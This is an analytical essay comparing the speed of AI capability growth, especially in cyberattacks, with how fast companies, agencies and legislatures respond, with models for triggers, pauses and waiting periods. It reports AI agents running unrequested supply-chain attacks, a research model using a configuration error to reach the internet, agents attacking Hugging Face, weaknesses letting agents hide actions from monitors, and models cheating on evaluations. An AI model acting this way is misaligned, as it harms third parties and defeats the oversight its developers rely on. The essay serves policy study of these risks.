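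AISI's tests of Astra were less reassuring. On 28 September the institute reported that the model carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which target software that others depend on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, so these figures do not describe ordinary use, but they do show that good results in OpenAI's own tests do not establish that it has corrected the behaviour.

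By then, OpenAI had paused training again. In September, less than four weeks after the company restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September.

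OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

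OpenAI responded faster the second time. In July it took nine days to discover an attack in progress, while in September it stopped work almost at once. Some of the improvement probably came from the new monitoring and some from everyone now being alert to the danger. The September incident also shows that the measures in place on 28 August were incomplete, so counting the response as finished on that date is generous to the company.

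### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can at first limit access to a dangerous capability to people who repair software. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to defensive partners under an initiative called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's effort to secure critical software at over $100 million. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. After the July attack, it gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users.

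Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about unrestricted models, because OpenAI had been adding cyber safeguards to its public releases since February and attackers may need time to learn a new tool.

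Restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to secure their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A small hospital is less likely than a large software company to be among the first trusted users, so it benefits mainly when its suppliers find flaws and send it updates.

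How long the head start lasts depends largely on when an open-weight model reaches the same level, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but on the cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

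The lag varies by model. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by about five months on narrow tasks, but on the corporate network it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. It was also far cheaper, at just over a dollar for a full attempt. A lag of 4 to 7 months behind Mythos Preview would have given defenders until some time between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump of April 2026.

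Some repairs during this period were quick. OpenAI reported flaws in Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, to its vendor, JFrog. On 21 July OpenAI was still working with JFrog on a fix. A week later, Willison (2026) linked to release notes for a new version that credited OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities. Customers still had to install the new version, but a vendor that knows about a flaw and controls the code can respond within days.

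Brotli is a widely used data compression tool. Its developers corrected an error in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew that the error created a security risk. They did not release a new version until after OpenAI found the vulnerability while testing its defences in the autumn. Most users went without the correction for at least seven months, so writing a fix can take up only a small part of the response time.

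### Speed ratios for companies, agencies and legislatures

The calculation requires an estimate of how long success rates take to rise from 10% to 90%. Opus 4.6 had no successes in ten attempts on the corporate network in February, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 10%. Mythos Preview had reached 60% by May. Assuming the 10% rate for Opus 4.6, a logistic curve through those two points gives about five months. The rise seems slower on the expert-level tasks, where success went from zero to 73% in about a year, so the table also uses twelve months.

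| Response | Assumed response time | Speed ratio for a 5-month climb | Speed ratio for a 12-month climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency changes its own tests | 2 months | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A company changes its training and security | 3 months | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| A legislature passes a narrow law | 12 months | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| An agency writes a new binding rule | 18 months | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| A legislature passes a broad law | 51 months | 10 | 4.3 |

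The three months for a company run from OpenAI's first warning in late May to the restart on 28 August. The two months for an agency's own tests come from AISI's incident and its October update. The narrow law is based on California's SB 53, and the broad one on the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Both counts start at the formal proposal, so they leave out the time lawmakers needed to notice the problem. The 18 months for a binding rule is the illustrative figure used earlier, not a measurement.

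OpenAI's ratio was below 1, but its response came too late for Hugging Face. The attack began six or seven weeks after the first warning, long before the new security measures were in place. This was possible because a speed ratio compares the response time with the length of the whole climb, and harm can occur partway through. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, it would have had a temporary measure in effect about a month after the first warning, for a ratio of roughly 0.2 on the five-month climb.

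The open-weight lag gives governments more time to respond to misuse by outsiders, though it does nothing to prevent accidents inside a developer. The lag adds 4 to 7 months to the five-month climb, so an attacker can run a similar model without restrictions after 9 to 12 months. The ratio for a narrow law then falls from 2.4 to between 1.0 and 1.3, so a fast legislature could be nearly in time. A new agency rule, with a ratio of 1.5 to 2.0, would still come too late.

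In the Hugging Face case, deciding sooner after noticing the problem would have helped most, and OpenAI could make that possible by changing an internal rule. In the Medicare case, more time was lost in noticing the problem, and the Australian government could not act until it was told. Legislatures lose most of their time after a danger becomes public, so better monitoring inside companies would let them start sooner but not work much faster.

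### How far the cyber record applies to other risks

People can repair a cybersecurity weakness unusually quickly once they know about it. A vendor can send the same update to thousands of customers in a day, while a government facing a new biological threat may have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. A company's three-month response on cybersecurity is therefore a poor guide to how fast society could respond to other dangers, even if AI capabilities in those areas rose at the same speed.

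Success at hacking is also easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning, so the capability probably rises faster than in fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is. Clear results also help evaluators notice the rise, but their tests can still mislead. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so people still have to examine how a model succeeded. In fields where success is harder to judge, capability could rise more slowly and the rise could take longer to detect, so the speed ratio might be higher or lower than in cybersecurity.

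AISI also measured the five-month climb on simulated networks, or ranges, that are easier to attack than many real networks. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it is building ranges with active defences to find out. Success against such systems might rise later and more slowly than it did on the current ranges.

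The July attack is evidence that the abilities measured on AISI's simulated ranges carry over to real systems, as OpenAI (2026) concluded. But the attack involved hundreds of agents and far more computing power than most customers could use, and Hugging Face's defenders detected it and ended it two days later. A school or small hospital may have nobody watching its network at weekends, and its defences may be closer to AISI's undefended range than to Hugging Face's.

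## Ways to bring capability growth and response time closer together

A response that takes a year can still be ready in time for a capability that develops in ten months, if it starts early enough. Slower capability growth or faster institutions would also help, and some protections work without any warning.

### Starting earlier

Suppose that a capability doubles every $T$ months and a response takes $L$ months. The capability grows by a factor of $2^{L/T}$ while people are responding. If $D$ is the dangerous level, the response therefore has to begin when the capability reaches

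$$\text{trigger} = \frac{D}{2^{L/T}}.$$

The table shows how many times lower than the dangerous level the trigger has to be.

| Response time | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 36 months | 4,096 | 512 | 23 |

At the recent pace of about four months per doubling, a narrow law that takes a year needs an eightfold buffer, and a broader law that takes three years needs a 512-fold buffer. Suppose a kind of cyberattack becomes dangerous when models have a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. A one-year response would have to begin when the horizon is 20 hours, and a three-year response when it is 19 minutes, which models passed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024.

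The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time falls from four months to three just after the trigger, an eightfold buffer lasts nine months instead of twelve. METR's measurements of time horizons have also usually been uncertain by about a factor of two, and allowing for that would double the buffer to sixteenfold.

A wide buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level brings false alarms, because a capability far below that level may stop improving or may never lead to the harm people feared. Suppose, as an illustration, that at each doubling there is a 90% chance that the capability keeps growing towards real danger. A trigger three doublings below the dangerous level then gives a false alarm 27% of the time, and a trigger nine doublings below gives one 61% of the time. Any chance below 100% would give the wider buffer more false alarms. Each false alarm burdens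 developers and users for no benefit and probably makes officials slower to act on the next alarm.

Officials can limit the burden of acting early by starting with the least disruptive steps. They can commission tests, hire staff and draft a law at a distant trigger, and leave the more disruptive restrictions for a nearer trigger. If drafting and negotiation take two of the three years, finishing them in advance leaves one year of work, so the restrictions need only an eightfold buffer.

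### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company or government states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a specified capability level. Anthropic based its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

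In a February 2026 post, Anthropic (2026) credited its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing the company to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. Anthropic put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic found the capability levels much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

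The threshold for AI research has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the average 2018 to 2024 pace into one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, but its baseline was a later period than the policy's, and AI accounted for only part of the acceleration. Checking whether a model has crossed the threshold still requires converting one measure into the other.

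A commitment also has to hold when it becomes hard to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

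Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will try to follow the industry recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

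This reasoning is sound if a pause by one company leaves the overall risk unchanged. It also shows that a company can repeal its own trigger when keeping it would be a competitive disadvantage, which is when outsiders most need it to stay in place. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, was meant to avoid this problem by having developers coordinate their pauses based on evaluations. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this agreement did not produce a binding scheme.

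### Slowing capability growth

Slower growth gives every institution more time. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the buffer for a three-year response would shrink from 512 to 23.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they believed that competition kept any company or country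 from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed the effort.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Even on the longer estimate, a law that takes a year would arrive only just in time.

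Amodei thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. Current models are much better to study, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

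Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

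### Rivals, antitrust law and motives

Competition makes a voluntary slowdown hard to sustain. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing regardless of what the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei's first essay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

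A law that covers every American developer would remove that problem within the United States but not abroad. Amodei says leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a law lengthened the American doubling time from four months to eight while the Chinese doubling time stayed at four, the American lead would shrink by six months each year. A six-month lead would then last one year, and a twelve-month lead would last two. This is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers may find it harder to advance the frontier than to follow it. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese developers down.

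Antitrust law also makes cooperation difficult, because it generally prevents competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate anyway, but state legislators cannot exempt companies from federal antitrust law. Companies would not need such an agreement if a regulator imposed the same limit on all of them.

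Some critics distrust the people making the proposal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect established companies from new ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic make the decisions, but they don't show that the current pace is safe, and Amodei himself asks for legislation. A law could also spare small developers by applying only to those near the frontier.

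### What companies had done by December 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced some voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would extend the delay if its security and safety work was not good enough by then.

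Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next AI model by more than six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The article also reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and that over 100 more were due to follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

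If a capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay is about a third of a doubling. Even if the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress, the capability would end up only about 21% lower than without the delay, and only at one company. As with OpenAI's pauses after its security incidents, the repairs probably mattered more than the lost time.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is sufficient. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

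Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security research may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

How much this slows progress depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it makes research $s$ times as fast as the old model did, a wait of $W$ days costs

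$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of research at the new pace, because researchers can keep using the old model. With a 1.2-fold gain, a 14-day wait costs a little over two days and a 90-day wait costs 15. With a tenfold gain, the costs are about 13 and 81 days. The rule barely affects ordinary improvement and becomes much stricter if models begin to speed up research dramatically, which is what Amodei wants it to do.

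In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) still considers 14 days hopelessly short. He imagines that self-improvement takes off with six more generations of models to go. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, about as long as OpenAI needed to change its training and security after its first warning. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which could be enough for a narrow law. Häggström would prefer to stop altogether.

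### When a slowdown makes later growth steeper

A slowdown may also store up progress. If developers stop large training runs but keep installing chips and improving their methods, the first run after the slowdown can use all the added chips and better methods.

Suppose a halt to large runs lasts $P$ months, and developers later recover a share $f$ of the progress they would otherwise have made. Once they have caught up as far as they can, the lasting delay is

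$$(1-f)P.$$

If developers recover all the growth in effective compute they missed during a one-year halt, the halt causes no lasting delay. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, the first training run after the halt would be ten times larger than the last one before it. On the sharp emergence curve described earlier, success could go from 10% to 90% in one release, without the intermediate models that researchers would have studied during the year. If developers recover half the growth, the jump is half an order of magnitude (about threefold), and later capabilities arrive six months late.

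The objection therefore holds when a rule limits the use of chips and ideas but not their accumulation, and then ends all at once. The result can be worse than no slowdown if institutions have not used the extra time. If progress recovers fully after a halt, the halt still delays any dangerous capability that would have arrived during it, because nobody trains the larger model until the halt ends, but it does not delay one that would have arrived later.

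After a long slowdown, developers would probably recover well below 100% of the lost progress. Researchers learn which methods work partly by training large models, so they would have fewer results to build on. Investors might also buy fewer chips if developers could not use them. Anthropic's six-week delay is a mixed case because the company continued small-scale research, which it can use later, but moved staff from improving the next model's capabilities to safety work.

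A waiting period leaves developers less progress to recover afterward than a ban on training does, because the research a new model would have done during the wait is mostly lost. Regulators could also prevent a jump at the end of a training halt by lifting the limit in stages. For example, they might first allow a fourfold increase in effective compute, then require an evaluation before the next increase. The pauses of 2026 were too short and too limited to show how much progress developers would recover after a longer one.

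### Speeding up institutions

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Some steps in a response can go much faster than they do now, but others depend on people agreeing.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies can shorten the time it takes to notice a capability, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. An evaluator with continuous access to unreleased models could have seen Anthropic's acceleration well before METR's investigation revealed it.

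In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that companies have been less open than they promised because full access would expose their trade secrets. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset its client. A regulator could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. But even an independent evaluator can only report a danger, and the company may not act on the report. OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after a warning in June.

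A legislature can speed up decisions by setting the aims and limits of an agency's powers in advance, so that the agency can act without a new law. Under Amodei's proposals, an agency could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following clear procedures. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, replied that Amodei had a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. Appeals to a court and orders that expire unless the agency renews them would reduce the risk of officials misusing this power. A court can hear an appeal while the order is in force, so these checks need not delay an urgent decision.

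Some rules could adjust automatically. For instance, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could fall each year by the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency. That would keep increasingly capable models from falling below the threshold, but an overestimate would bring small developers under rules meant for the largest.

Liu proposes that responses to the effects of robots on work start automatically when set thresholds are crossed. In his example, a review of a warehouse operator begins if its robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. In highly exposed sectors, an employer-financed fund would pay for retraining and wage insurance without waiting for a new programme. Liu says the thresholds are illustrative and companies may manipulate the figures they report, so he wants outside checks and regular revisions.

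AI can help regulators read and draft documents. It could search a developer's records for signs of trouble, compare thousands of comments on a proposed rule, or check a draft for conflicts with existing law. Procurement rules and worries about data privacy may keep officials from using the best models, so governments would have to solve those problems in advance. The models could also mislead the people who rely on them. Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and also be able to manipulate the evidence.

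These improvements have a limit. Let $L$ be the total response time and $N$ the part that people spend on consultation, negotiation and consent. If everything else becomes $k$ times as fast, the response takes

$$N+\frac{L-N}{k}.$$

Suppose an 18-month rulemaking includes six months of consultation and negotiation. Doing the other twelve months of work ten times as fast would cut the total to about seven months. For a ten-month climb in capability, the speed ratio would fall from 1.8 to 0.7, so the rule could take effect before success reaches 90%. In the EU, however, negotiation took 39 of the 51 months before the duties for general-purpose models applied, so those duties would have taken more than three years even if all the other work had taken no time.

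Negotiation is slow partly because people have to learn what they are agreeing to and find out what others will accept. A model can draft a compromise in a minute, but it cannot consent on behalf of a parliament or a foreign government. Making a rule without that consent would be faster, but the rule would be less legitimate, and people who had no say in it would be more likely to resist or repeal it. Legislators can give their consent in advance. A law that grants an agency emergency powers takes as long to negotiate as any other, but the agency can then use those powers within days when a capability appears.

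### Preparing without a warning

Institutions can avoid a delay in responding to a danger by putting measures in place before it arrives. This matters most if progress becomes too fast for any institution to follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider this likely, arguing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

Their argument depends on how fast AI research could grow once it matches the total effort of human researchers. They estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and that the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. The estimate assumes that the trends continue and that AI can replace human researchers,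 which had not happened by late 2026.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of progress in a decade by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this version, the United States starts building an atomic bomb in October 1926 and drops it on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that his brother's government would have chosen a different and much riskier course if forced to decide in a day.

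If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people would still think, learn and talk at their old speed, and events on fixed schedules, such as elections, would not come sooner. They compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Some technologies would also speed up more than others. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly, but drug development depends on slow experiments, so a dangerous biological design might arrive long before the medicine that protects against it.

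MacAskill and Moorhouse agree only in some cases with people who would leave these problems to advanced AI because it should be better at solving them. They see little point in searching for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it far faster. But some dangers will arrive before the AI that could manage them, and new treaties and institutions may take years to negotiate, however good the AI's advice is.

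Some agreements are also possible only before people know who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could both gain by agreeing to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to sign.

Societies can also adapt to dangerous capabilities that will spread whatever the leading developers do. Cyber capabilities, for example, reach open-weight models within months. A hospital can limit the damage from a cyberattack, whoever carries it out, by keeping offline backups and practising working without its computers. Against biological attacks, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and installing far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. Altman suggested slowing AI development so that society has time to "harden" (Axios).

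Nobody can prepare for every danger, and money spent preparing for the wrong one is wasted. Even a careful planner in 1925 would have missed many of the main problems of the next hundred years. The safest investments are therefore measures that are useful however AI develops. For example, clean indoor air also reduces ordinary infections, and backups also protect against fires and faulty software. Governments can justify such measures even if capability growth slows down. Measures that make sense only if AI creates one specific danger are harder to justify, and it may be better to plan them in detail but wait for a trigger before paying for them.
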